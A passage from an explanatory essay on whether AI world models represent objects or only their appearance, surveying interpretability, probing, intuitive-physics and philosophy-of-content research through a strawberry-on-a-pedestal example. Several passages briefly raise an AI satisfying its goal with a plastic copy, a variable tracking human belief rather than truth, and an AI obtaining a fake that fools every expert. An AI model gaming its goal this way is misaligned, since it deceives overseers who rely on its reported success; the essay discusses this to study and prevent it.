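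Astra lost the least, about 11 percentage points on average, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 20. When Liu and colleagues hid some cups and blocks from the main camera but left their reflections visible, Astra touched the real cups in every attempt, while the two other controllers in that test did so in at most 27% of attempts. The wrist cameras could still see some of the objects, so Astra may not have worked out their positions from the reflections. The comparison is also rough because the controllers had different limits on how long they could run.

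### Moving the camera

A robot with an ordinary camera can often tell a picture from an object by moving. When a camera with a focal length of $f$ pixels moves sideways by a distance $b$, a point at distance $z$ shifts in the image by

$$\frac{f\,b}{z}$$

pixels. Take a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a movement of 5 cm and a photograph facing the camera from 50 cm away. Every point on the photograph shifts by 100 pixels. On a real strawberry, whose nearest point is 2 cm closer than its edge, the edge shifts by 100 pixels and the nearest point by 104.

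Karim, Samin and colleagues (2026), in *Less Than Meets the Eye*, built a system that uses such differences. It starts from one image and considers four explanations, namely that the camera is looking directly at the scene, at a flat display, at a mirror or through a window. It then predicts what the camera would see after each of a set of possible movements and chooses the one that best separates the explanations. If $\Delta_{ij}(a)$ is the difference between the predictions of explanations $i$ and $j$ after movement $a$, and $\varepsilon$ is the smallest difference that counts, the system can't separate the two when

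$$\max_{a} \Delta_{ij}(a) < \varepsilon$$

The system declines to answer if both explanations are still plausible. In simulated scenes with exact position data, it answered 61% of the time, and all of those answers were right. Without the option to decline, it gave confident answers in 76% of the scenes where no available movement could show which explanation was right.

This is closer to a world model that represents the difference between an object and its picture, because the system predicts how each would behave and acts to find out which is there. Outside simulation, in tests with real displays, moving the camera once reduced the typical error in locating the surface by about a third across twelve networks that estimate depth from a single image.

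But people wrote the four explanations by hand, and none of them covered strongly curved mirrors. When Karim and colleagues showed the system such mirrors, it gave wrong answers 57% of the time. They reduced this to 12% by making it reject scenes that none of its explanations fitted well.

That check wouldn't catch a plastic strawberry, because the explanation "looking directly at the scene" fits it too. Adding "plastic strawberry" as a fifth explanation wouldn't help. If the copy has the same shape and colouring as the fruit, $\Delta$ is zero for every camera movement, and the system would have to decline to answer. *RoboFake* (2026) describes the same problem with faces. Some identity checks require movement or a response to rule out photographs, but a humanlike robot could supply both. Today's robot faces don't look human enough for this, but a plastic strawberry doesn't need to move to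 pass for a real one. To identify it, a robot would have to squeeze it, smell it or wait to see whether it rots.

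## Whether world models track physical state that cannot be seen

A strawberry covered by a cup is still on the pedestal but no longer appears in the image. A single webcam frame also doesn't show the strawberry's weight or how it gives when a gripper squeezes it. To represent these facts, a world model must infer them from earlier frames or other sensors. Researchers have looked for this kind of hidden state in trained models, first in a board game and more recently in video models and robots.

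### A board the network never saw

In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it any picture or description of the board. According to *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026), probes could then recover the state of the board from the network's activations after each move. When Li's group edited the activations to represent a different board position, the network's predicted moves changed to fit that position.

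A probe's results depend partly on how researchers describe the state. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, note that probes gave different results for the ordinary game board and for a version that swaps the colours according to whose turn it is. A probe for "strawberry on the pedestal" could likewise fail because the model represents the scene in other terms, such as "thing I can pick up".

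Othello is also an easy case, because the squares never change and the list of moves determines the board exactly, whereas a video contains no such list.

### Objects that vanish

Researchers borrowed a method for testing video models from the study of infants, who look longer at events that shouldn't happen. The IntPhys benchmark pairs a physically possible video with a matched impossible one, in which an object vanishes, changes shape or jumps to a new path. Meta's V-JEPA learns from ordinary video by predicting its own internal representation of hidden parts. If it represents objects as persisting, its predictions should be worse for the impossible video. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) reports that V-JEPA identified the impossible video 98% of the time on IntPhys and 62% on another benchmark,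 InfLevel. Models that predict pixels did little better than chance.

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) studied V-JEPA 2 and a large version of VideoMAE-v2, which learns by filling in missing pixels. They trained a probe at every layer to distinguish physically possible videos from impossible ones. In V-JEPA 2, the probes' accuracy was near 50% in the early layers, jumped to about 85–95% a third of the way through the model, and declined towards the output. The large VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar jump.

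Joseph and colleagues then asked whether these models work like a physics engine, the software that moves objects in a video game. A physics engine stores each object's position and velocity once and uses those entries for every calculation. Using videos of a single rolling ball, they found that probes could read its speed from the earliest layers, but its direction only from the layers where the jump occurs. A model that worked like a physics engine would use the same representation of direction to judge whether an event was possible. But only 7–13% of the representation used for those judgements overlapped with the one for direction, about as much as chance would produce.

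The ball's direction was spread over 40 to 50 dimensions. When Joseph and colleagues changed one of them to turn the decoded direction towards a target, the result was still more than 80° off, but changing all of them together brought it within half a degree. Information about direction also became available from many parts of the image, not just from where the ball was.

Both abilities depend partly on certain attention heads (components that pass information between parts of a video) that concentrate on nearby places and moments. Suppressing this local processing reduced the $R^2$ of direction readings from 0.97 to 0.14, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. It also reduced accuracy on impossible videos from 78% to 62%, but hardly affected the recognition of objects in still pictures.

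These models clearly keep information about how things move over time. But a designer looking inside one for its representation of the strawberry would have to combine dozens of dimensions just to describe the strawberry's motion, and other parts of the model might not use those dimensions.

### Steering a model's sense of the possible

In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) tried to change such judgements in a smaller VideoMAE model with 12 layers. Alam trained a probe to detect impossible videos from the activations at a middle layer, where it was right 70% of the time, and then added the probe's direction to those activations. Adding enough of it made the probe classify every video as impossible, and subtracting the same amount made it classify every video as possible. Alam concludes that physical reasoning in the model can be steered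 directly.

The experiment doesn't support this, because the probe that supplied the direction also measured the effect. If the probe computes a score $w \cdot h + b$ from the activations $h$, adding its direction with strength $\alpha$ gives

$$w \cdot \left(h + \alpha \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}\right) + b = (w \cdot h + b) + \alpha \lVert w \rVert$$

The score rises by $\alpha \lVert w \rVert$ whatever the direction means. A probe trained on random labels would respond the same way.

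Alam also reports that intervening at later layers had no effect. This isn't evidence that the representation of physics is in the earlier layers, as Alam takes it to be, because information in this model travels only forwards, so a change at a later layer couldn't have reached the probe. A better test would check whether the intervention changes the model's own predictions, such as how it fills in a hidden part of the video. Joseph and colleagues' steering has a similar weakness, since they also judged it by what probes decoded. The Othello result is stronger because the network's own predicted moves changed.

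### What prediction error measures

V-JEPA's high score on IntPhys suggests that its prediction error could measure physical surprise. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested this in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* with videos of a sphere falling toward either a solid platform or an opening. In each case, the sphere either stopped at platform height or kept falling. Stopping over the opening and falling through the platform are physically impossible.

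V-JEPA 2 saw the first 12 of 48 frames and predicted the rest. On average its error was higher when the sphere stopped, whether or not there was anything to stop it. Hristov and colleagues then chose an error threshold on separate videos and flagged everything above it as impossible. Their accuracy figures imply roughly these results:

| Event | Physically possible? | Share flagged as impossible |
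|---|---|---|
| Stops on the platform | Yes | 100% |
| Falls through the platform | No | 54% |
| Falls through the opening | Yes | 38% |
| Stops in mid-air over the opening | No | 99% |

The model did worse than chance on the platform. It may be somewhat sensitive to solidity, because a fall through the platform set off the alarm more often than a fall through the opening. But this is weak evidence, because the two scenes also differ in their shadows and in what they hide from view.

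Prediction error also responded to changes unrelated to physics. In real-looking clips of colliding objects, replacing the video with a single repeated frame raised the average error, even though a motionless scene is physically the easiest to predict. Shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered the average error.

Hristov and colleagues also trained probes on IntPhys2, a newer set of possible and impossible videos. Using V-JEPA 2's activations, the probes identified changes in appearance 98% of the time, but distinguished possible from impossible events only 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The 98% score on the original IntPhys is therefore a poor guide to how well these models do elsewhere. If a designer used prediction error to check whether an AI expects a covered strawberry to stay put, a low error could just mean that the video was easy to predict.

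### Weight and firmness

A convincing plastic strawberry looks like the fruit but may differ in weight and is usually firmer. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, built a simulation with this kind of difference. In PokeWorld, a robot finger pushes an object around a flat arena. The object always looks the same, but its mass $m$, drag $\gamma$ and stiffness $k$ change from one episode to the next. Away from the walls, its velocity $v$ obeys

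$$m\,\frac{dv}{dt} = f - \gamma m v, \qquad \lvert f \rvert = k\,d^{3/2}$$

where $f$ is the force from the finger and $d$ is how far the finger presses in. Mass shows in how much a push changes the object's speed, drag in how quickly the object slows down afterwards, and stiffness mainly in how sharply the force rises on contact.

Tan and colleagues trained several world models that differed in what they received and what they had to predict. All of them predicted their own future representations of what they sensed, and some also predicted future readings from particular sensors. The table gives the $R^2$ of probes that tried to read each property from the trained models:

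| Model receives | Sensor readings it also predicts | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | None | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Camera, finger position, touch | None | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Camera | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Camera, finger position, touch | Finger position, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

The second model received touch input at every contact, yet the probes couldn't recover stiffness from it. The third received no touch input but was trained to predict the finger's touch signals, and it did represent stiffness. Tan and colleagues attribute this to the training objective. Squared error is lowest when a model predicts the average outcome given the information it has, so representing a property helps only if the property changes that average. Stiffness barely affects how the object moves, so tracking it hardly reduces the error of a model that doesn't have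 to predict touch.

Recordings from real robots showed the same pattern. A probe could read the current contact force from an untrained network that received the force as an input, with an $R^2$ of 0.91. After the network was trained to predict only its own representations, the $R^2$ fell to −0.16. When the training also included predicting force and the robot's pose, the $R^2$ was 0.88. A robot with a good touch sensor could therefore lose the information that distinguishes fruit from plastic if its training doesn't require the network to keep that information.

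Even when a probe can read a property, the model may not use it. Tan and colleagues measured use by comparing how much the model's forecast $\hat y$ depends on a property $\theta$ with how much the true outcome $y$ does:

$$S = \frac{\text{change in } \hat y \text{ per unit of } \theta}{\text{change in } y \text{ per unit of } \theta}$$

$S$ is 1 if the forecast depends on the property as it should and 0 if it does not depend on it. Probes read drag rather poorly from one model, but its forecasts of how far an object would glide had an $S$ of 1.04. Another model had extra training that made hidden properties easier to read from it. Probes read drag from this model almost perfectly while the object was gliding, yet it predicted that objects with more drag would glide *further*.

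These were small models in a two-dimensional world, and larger ones may keep more by default, although the explanation doesn't depend on size.

### Good predictions without the mechanics

A model can also predict well without learning the laws behind what it predicts. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns. It predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then trained it further on a small number of examples of the gravitational force on each planet. If it had learned Newton's mechanics, a few examples should have been enough, because the force follows from the masses and the distance:

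$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The network predicted forces poorly. When Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best fit its predictions, they got a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems.

Part of this failure may have been unavoidable. The force depends on the planet's mass, but a light planet's mass hardly affects its orbit around a heavy sun, so the network had little evidence of it. The comparison model that recovered Newton's law received the true masses. But the lack of evidence about mass doesn't explain why none of the five formulas made the force inversely proportional to the square of the distance, since the network could work out the distance from the positions.

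Vafa and colleagues' general method is to give a trained model many small new tasks and see how it answers cases the task data don't cover. They call this an *inductive bias probe*, since a learner's inductive bias is what it tends to assume when the data leave a question open. For yes-or-no tasks, they calculate the probability that the model gives the same answer for two inputs that correspond to the same state of the world, and the probability that it gives different answers for two inputs that correspond to different states.

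On Othello, a network trained on millions of games scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second, while an untrained network of the same design scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training to predict moves had therefore made the network less likely to tell different boards apart. This seems to be because different boards can allow the same next moves, and the trained network tended to treat such boards alike. When Vafa and colleagues trained another kind of network to draw the board, it often got the discs wrong but still drew a board with the correct legal moves.

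This doesn't contradict the earlier Othello experiments, which showed that the board can be read from a network's activations. Vafa and colleagues instead tested whether a network relies on the board when it learns something new. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa adds that the question was what models have done so far, not what they can do.

### Succeeding without an accurate model

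AIs that act could be under more pressure to get the physics right, because a bad prediction can spoil a plan. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) tested three world-model agents (DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM) on simple tasks such as swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart.

They call a world model *faithful* if it meets two conditions. First, different states of the world must have different representations. Second, predicting must agree with looking. If $r(s)$ is the model's representation of state $s$, $f$ is what the world really does after action $a$, and $\hat f$ is what the model predicts, then

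$$\hat f\big(r(s), a\big) = r\big(f(s,a)\big)$$

Suppose the AI in the pedestal example imagines pushing the strawberry to the left. The state it imagines should match the one it would infer if it actually pushed the strawberry and looked at the result. To measure this, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider had each model predict many steps ahead without looking, then compared its predictions with what it would have inferred from the camera. They call the $R^2$ of this comparison *latent rollout consistency*.

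The pole task shows how little this can have to do with success. "True state" means that the model received the exact positions and velocities, and "image and velocity" that it received one camera frame and the true velocities:

| Model and input | Consistency after 10 steps | Consistency after 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97% | 83% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, image and velocity | 80% | 5% | 865 |
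| LeWM, true state | 100% | 100% | 757 |
| LeWM, image and velocity | 99% | 94% | 195 |

With images, TD-MPC2's predictions were almost worthless after 30 steps, but it still did the task nearly as well as before. Its training rewards success directly, so it may have learned shortcuts, or its policy may make up for the bad predictions. LeWM learns only to predict and uses its predictions to plan. It predicted much better over 30 steps but failed at the task, perhaps because swinging up the pole takes more than 30 steps.

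Velocity was one of the main difficulties. A single image doesn't contain it, so the models have to infer it from several frames, and they represented it less accurately than position. In another experiment, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave LeWM the full state, scrambled in a way that could be exactly undone. LeWM managed the task after one layer of scrambling but failed after two, even though no information was missing.

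They conclude that none of the models they studied solves its task by faithfully modelling the environment. This fits the models that learned from images, but it is too strong for LeWM with the true state, which came very close to modelling the environment faithfully. They present their results as counterexamples, not proof that all world models fail this way. So in the pedestal case, an AI's success at fetching strawberries wouldn't show that its world model represents them accurately.

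### Tools made for language models

Some of these questions are hard to answer because researchers built most interpretability tools for language models. Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Lens, Many Worlds* that most methods consist of reading an activation, perhaps overwriting it, and observing the effect. The standard software does this for models that process a sequence of words through a stack of layers. It has no built-in way to represent an action, a step of the environment or an imagined future, so researchers rewrite their tools for each kind of world model and can't easily compare the results.

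Challagundla and colleagues offer a common interface, WorldModelLens. Its most useful function for the strawberry problem would replay a recorded episode with one activation changed and show how the model's predicted future changes. So far they have demonstrated the full set of analyses only on I-JEPA, a model of still images that takes no actions, so the functions designed for agents are largely untried. Researchers have also studied individual agents. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider cite a 2025 attempt by Sobotka and colleagues to reverse-engineer the memory of DreamerV3, which is where the agent would have to represent a covered strawberry.

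Models like V-JEPA pose a further difficulty because they never turn their predictions into pictures that a person could check. Liu (2026) warns in *Probing the Latent World* that attaching a language model to describe the representations could mislead, since it may fill in plausible details from its own knowledge. Liu instead sorted V-JEPA 2's representations into eight symbols and checked whether the symbols varied with the kind of action. They varied only slightly, carrying at most 0.12 bits of information about the action out of a possible 3.

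### From position and motion to an object

Researchers have read position, speed, direction, contact force and, with the right training, stiffness from world models. A variable for an object would also have to stay active for as long as the object exists and link the object's properties. The experiments give little evidence about whether models have such a variable. Othello's squares and PokeWorld's single object are always present, so those experiments can't test whether a variable tracks an object's existence. The probes for impossible videos come closer to testing this, because in some of those videos an object vanishes. But such a probe detects that something went wrong, which a model could register without having a variable for the object.

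A more direct test would use two videos that end with several seconds of identical footage of a closed cup. In both, the cup covers a strawberry, but in the second a hand then visibly takes the strawberry out and puts the cup back. A variable that tracks the strawberry should be on at the end of the first video and off at the end of the second. Researchers could then switch the variable and see what the model predicts will appear when the cup comes off, and whether it predicts that a gripper will touch something soft. If one switch changed both predictions, the model would be treating the strawberry as an object. If each prediction needed its own set of changes, as Joseph and colleagues' results might suggest, a designer would have several partial representations of the strawberry and no single variable to use as the goal.

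## How to tell whether a variable found in a model is the object or a correlate

If researchers find one variable that changes both predictions about the cup, they still don't know what it represents. Suppose it is active for strawberries and also for good plastic copies. It could represent "strawberry" and be wrong about the copies, or represent "strawberry or copy" and be right about both. Philosophers have debated the same problem about thoughts since the 1980s, and their answers suggest tests for a network.

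### What makes a state mean "strawberry"

Jerry Fodor showed why the simplest theory, that a thought is about whatever causes it, can't be right. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), Joan sees a small fox and thinks it is a cat. If her thought were about whatever causes it, its content would be "a cat or a small fox", and she wouldn't have made a mistake. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, after the "or". The theory also can't explain why Joan's thoughts are about cats and not the patterns cats produce on her retina, since those patterns cause the thoughts too.

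Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply the problem to neural networks. A correlation between an activation and an object doesn't settle what the activation represents, and neither does agreement between networks, which was the evidence for *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They cite a 2026 analysis by Gröger and colleagues, who proved that larger networks have more chance correlations. When Gröger's group corrected for this, many of the reported similarities between networks disappeared, but some of the more local ones remained.

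Fred Dretske proposed that a state means what it has the function of indicating. His test case was an ocean bacterium whose tiny internal magnets guide it down to mud that contains little oxygen. A bar magnet can lead it up into oxygen-rich water, which kills it. The bacterium seems to have made a mistake if its magnets have the function of indicating low oxygen, but not if they have the function of indicating the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske concluded that one way of detecting a thing isn't enough to settle what a state means. Adding a second way isn't enough either, because the state could mean "this magnetic field or that level of light". He therefore required a creature to be able to keep learning new ways of detecting the same thing, so that no fixed list of signals could be what the state means. Philosophers still dispute whether this requirement solves the problem.

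Dretske's idea suggests testing the variable by adding a sensor. Researchers could find the strawberry variable in a network that has only a camera, add a smell sensor, and continue training. If the smell of a hidden strawberry comes to activate the original variable, that variable behaves as a representation of the object should. If the network develops a separate variable for the smell, the original one probably represents how strawberries look.

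Ruth Millikan works out what a state represents by looking at the parts of the system that use it. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, and the signal that triggers the snap has helped frogs only when the thing was food, so on Millikan's theory the signal means "frog food". Karen Neander replies that the frog's visual system can't detect nutrition, so evolution can't have selected it for responding to nutrition. On her view the signal means "small, dark, moving thing". She excludes the pattern on the retina because evolution favoured a response to the pattern as a means of responding to the thing.

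For a network, training can take the place of evolution. Landau and Keren rely for this on Nicholas Shea, whose theory allows functions to come from learning. A test based on Millikan's theory would identify the later parts of the network that use the variable and determine what had to be true for that use to reduce errors in training. A variable used to forecast mould had to track fruit, but one used only to write captions could have tracked pictures. Neander's theory suggests asking which differences the variable could respond to at all.

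Millikan's and Neander's theories can give different answers about a plastic copy that the network can't distinguish from fruit. If the network learned a variable because it helped forecast mould, the variable would mean "strawberry" on Millikan's theory and "thing that looks like this" on Neander's. Designers don't need to settle that dispute, because the copy turns the variable on either way. An AI whose goal is to turn the variable on can therefore achieve it with plastic.

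Fodor's own answer is *asymmetric dependence*. Pictures trigger a strawberry thought only because strawberries do, but strawberries would still trigger it if pictures didn't. Researchers could test this in a network by removing the variable's response to real strawberries and checking whether its response to pictures also disappears. Removing its response to pictures instead should leave its response to real strawberries intact.

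The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes objections to Fodor's rule that apply to the pedestal. With a single camera, every strawberry reaches the variable through an image, so breaking the link from image to variable also breaks the link from strawberry to variable. But if strawberries turned blue, the red image would still trigger the variable, so by Fodor's rule the variable means the image. The rule also has trouble with things that can't be told apart. People once took two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, for a single stone, jade. Nothing could stop one from triggering the thought "jade" without also stopping the other, so neither link depends on the other in the one-way sense that Fodor's rule requires. The test would fail in the same way for a perfect plastic strawberry.

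### Information, use and error

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets three requirements for activations to represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information in its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that ordinary probing gives evidence only for the first requirement. *Representation in large language models* (2025) recommends combining probes with interventions.

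The third requirement is the most useful for the strawberry question. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a network that almost always judges correctly whether two inputs are the same. When it wrongly labels two inputs as the same, we can explain the error by saying that part of the network misrepresented them as the same. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* makes this testable by copying activations from an input that has a property into the network as it processes an input that lacks it. If the copied activations represent the property, the network should become predictably more likely to treat the second input as having it.

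A network's mistakes can show whether a variable stands for real fruit or only for its appearance. Suppose a plastic strawberry turns the variable on. If the network then predicts mould, it is using the variable as a sign of fruit, and the variable is wrong. If the network correctly predicts that the object will never rot, the variable stands for appearance, and the network keeps the information about fruit somewhere else.

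### Decoys in every combination

An invented example shows why ordinary test data can't tell the object from a correlate. Suppose 1,000 scenes appear to contain a strawberry, but only 980 do and 20 contain plastic copies. Another 1,000 scenes show nothing that looks like a strawberry, but 20 of them have a real one hidden in a closed box. The table shows how four probes would score if each read a different property perfectly.

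| What the probe reads | Fruit in view (980) | Plastic copy (20) | Fruit in closed box (20) | No fruit or copy (980) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like a strawberry | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 98% |
| Visible fruit | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | 99% |
| Fruit, or anything that looks like it | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | 99% |
| Fruit | Right | Right | Right | Right | 100% |

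The probe that reads only appearance scores 98%, both on the scenes that look like strawberries and overall. A real probe makes some random errors, so a score of 98% is compatible with any row. The rows differ on the plastic copies and the closed boxes, so researchers should report the score on each separately. With equal numbers of all four kinds of scene, the rows' accuracies would be 50%, 75%, 75% and 100%.

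Half the closed boxes in the test scenes should be empty, or the probe can learn to associate boxes with fruit. The network must also have had some evidence of the truth, such as earlier frames in which a hand puts the strawberry into the box or squeezes the copy. Without such evidence no probe could pass, and failure would show only that the sensors were inadequate. The copies used for testing should differ from those used for training, such as wax instead of plastic, so that the probe can't succeed by detecting plastic. Cohen and colleagues tested their real/look-alike direction on many kinds of look-alike but not on hidden objects.

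Researchers can also train the probe twice. They first train it only on scenes with fruit in view and scenes with empty pedestals, then test it on the decoys to see which property it picks up when the training data fit more than one. They then train it on all four kinds of scene to see whether the network has the information about fruit at all. If only the second probe passes, the network has the information, but designers who relied on ordinary data would have chosen the wrong variable.

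The labeller's belief is a third thing that the variable could track, and varying it separately gives eight kinds of scene:

| Strawberry there? | Looks like one? | Labeller believes it? | Example | Her label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fruit in plain view | Right |
| Yes | Yes | No | Fruit in a showroom bowl, which she takes for plastic | Wrong |
| Yes | No | Yes | Fruit that she saw go into the box | Right |
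| Yes | No | No | Fruit that went into the box while she was out | Wrong |
| No | Yes | Yes | Plastic copy that fools her | Wrong |
| No | Yes | No | Plastic copy that she has handled | Right |
| No | No | Yes | Box that someone emptied while she was out | Wrong |
| No | No | No | Empty pedestal | Right |

Her labels are wrong in exactly the four cases where her belief is wrong. An experimenter who set up the scenes can correct those labels, then check whether a variable tracks the strawberry or, like ARC's human simulator, tracks what the person believes. But if no human knows the truth, as when an AI obtains a copy that fools every expert, no human can correct the labels. Researchers can only simulate this situation by not telling the labeller facts that they know, and hope that a variable unaffected by her mistakes would also be unaffected by their own.

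### Why reading is weaker than intervening

A probe can succeed because of the data or its own training, with little help from the network. For example, a linear probe with 512 inputs can almost always fit any labels on 513 scenes, even labels chosen by coin toss. Testing the probe on new scenes detects this. But a probe can still pass that test if the property can be computed from the raw input, so researchers also try the same probe on an untrained network.

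Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, measured how far reading and intervening come apart. They trained networks of the same design on variants of Othello and on Rayworld, where two discs drift across a flat space and the network sees only a row of brightness values. They probed for the true state, edited the activations to represent a different state, and compared the network's next prediction with what the edited world would really produce. If $d_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction's distance from the original outcome and $d_{\text{new}}$ its distance from the edited one, the score is

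$$\text{Edit Index} = \frac{d_{\text{old}} - d_{\text{new}}}{d_{\text{old}} + d_{\text{new}}}$$

The table compares edits along the probe's direction with a method that learns a map from the true state to the activations and overwrites them. An edit score of +1 means the edit worked perfectly, and −1 means the prediction didn't move. A probe score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing without the network.

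| Environment | Linear probe score | Edit Index along the probe | Edit Index by overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Othello without flipping | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld | 0.872 | −0.10 | +0.59 |

In the second game, players never flip each other's discs, and every game fills the same checkerboard, so a disc's square determines its colour. Probes read the colours perfectly, even from an untrained network, but no edit could change a disc's colour alone. Brodjian and colleagues explain that prediction never requires the network to represent colour separately from position. Similarly, if everything that looked like a strawberry in training was real, a model might not represent being a real strawberry separately from looking like one.

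Rayworld shows why the probe used to make an edit shouldn't also be used to judge whether the edit worked, as it was in Alam's steering experiment. After a full-strength edit in Rayworld, the probe's output exactly matched the intended new position, but the predicted frame hardly changed.

### What interventions leave open

Overwriting worked in Rayworld, but apparently by writing part of the next frame rather than by setting a variable for the disc's position. Brodjian and colleagues concluded this after decoding the activations layer by layer. A rough version of the next frame formed a third of the way through the network, and overwriting began to succeed at the same point. Similarly, an edit that makes a model predict a strawberry on camera may change only the predicted picture, and not what the model represents on the pedestal. Researchers would have to check predictions that the picture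 doesn't determine, such as what cutting the object open would reveal.

Another common test swaps activations between inputs. To test whether certain activations represent "strawberry present", researchers run the network on an empty pedestal, replace those activations with ones from a strawberry scene, and see whether the output changes as expected. They would expect the same change if the activations represented "looks like a strawberry", so this swap can't distinguish the two hypotheses. Using activations from a scene with a strawberry in a closed box could distinguish them, because researchers would then expect a change only if the activations represented "strawberry present".

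Even a long series of successful swaps may mean little if researchers can choose any way of reading the variable from the activations. They usually look for a direction or a flat subspace, but a network might encode a property in a more complicated way. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that, with flexible enough maps between the hypothesis and the activations, swaps gave the predicted output over 80% of the time in networks with random weights. Those networks had learned nothing, so the success came from the maps. Researchers who allow any map may therefore find a strawberry variable in a network that has none, but allowing only simple maps may cause them to miss a real one.

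The same work notes earlier findings that many different algorithms can match one network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) asks whether this kind of interpretability can ever single out one explanation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) accept having several. Biologists study the same animal as organs, cells and molecules, and the best level depends on what they want to know. Having several explanations is reasonable for understanding a network, but less reassuring for choosing a goal. "Fruit" and "looks like fruit" may explain the network's past behaviour equally well and still lead an AI to do different things once plastic fruit is cheaper than real fruit.

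### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers don't always have to guess a concept and then look for it. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activations from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. It chooses directions $d_i$ of length 1 and strengths $f_i \ge 0$ to minimise

$$\Big\lVert h - \sum_i f_i d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

where $h$ is the activation and $\lambda$ sets the price of using features. The method needs no labels, which makes it attractive when the labels can't distinguish an object from its correlates.

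Autoencoders have produced many features that people can recognise, but there is no agreed way to decide which set of features is right. Williams and colleagues discuss *feature splitting*, in which the experimenter's choices affect how many features are found and how specific they are. One autoencoder might find a single strawberry feature, while a larger one might find separate features for punnets, jam labels and cartoons. They suggest that researchers judge each set by how well it supports prediction and intervention, because there may be no true set to find. *From Isolation to Entanglement* reported that each concept is spread over many features, which is another reason for caution.

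An autoencoder's penalty on feature activations can merge an object with its correlate even when the network represents them separately. Suppose a network represents "fruit" and "looks like a strawberry" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and an ordinary strawberry activates both. An autoencoder with one feature for each direction incurs a penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$ (times $\lambda$). A single feature halfway between them reconstructs the same activation with strength $\sqrt{2}$, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41 (times $\lambda$). If the autoencoder has enough features, the penalty is lowest with a combined feature for ordinary strawberries and separate ones for the exceptions. The combined feature would look like an excellent strawberry feature on inspection, but it would stop activating once the strawberry was shut in a box. Adding decoys to the data makes the average reduction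 in penalty smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

### What observation can't settle

Identifiability theory asks when data determine a model's latent variables. In general, observations alone don't. Suppose a strawberry's size $z_1$ and ripeness $z_2$ are independent and follow normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1, and a function $g$ turns them into an image, $x = g(z_1, z_2)$. Rotate the two variables by 45 degrees:

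$$w_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The new variables are also independent and normal, and another function can produce exactly the same images from them. We therefore can't tell from any number of photographs whether the images were generated from size and ripeness or from these two mixtures. We can tell in some cases, such as when the variables aren't normally distributed and the images are simple weighted sums of them, but a camera image isn't a simple sum.

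An intervention can distinguish the true variables, $z_1$ and $z_2$, from the mixtures, $w_1$ and $w_2$. If someone swaps the strawberry for one that is a unit larger and equally ripe, $z_1$ changes by 1 and $z_2$ stays the same, while $w_1$ and $w_2$ both change by about 0.71 in magnitude. Anyone who knows that the swap altered a single variable can reject the mixtures. This assumes that the swap altered only one variable, that the observer knows it did, and that the sensors register the change. A webcam can't register a swap from a fruit to a visually perfect copy, so the swap provides no information unless someone also squeezes or cuts the object.

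Resani and Shi (2026), in *Do-JEPA*, built interventions into the training of a world model. Their simulator can return to an exact earlier moment, so they could compute two futures from the same starting point, one that follows an action $a$ and one that follows a baseline action $a_\varnothing$, usually doing nothing. The model learned to predict the difference between the two futures:

$$\Delta z = z^{a} - z^{a_\varnothing}$$

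Since everything else is the same in both runs, the difference is what the action caused.

In one artificial world with four objects and three irrelevant variables, a hidden cause made the irrelevant variables change along with the action during training. A model that had to pick one variable as the place where the action takes effect picked an irrelevant one in every test. When Resani and Shi also trained it on which variable changed first in paired runs, it picked the right object 99.95% of the time. Prediction error didn't reveal the mistake, because the most accurate model had no way to represent where an action takes effect. With images as input, training one model to compare paired runs reduced its error about the effects of actions by 28%, relative to a model trained on the same runs without comparing them. Resani and Shi don't claim to recover the true causal variables from images.

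### Could a robot make its own interventions?

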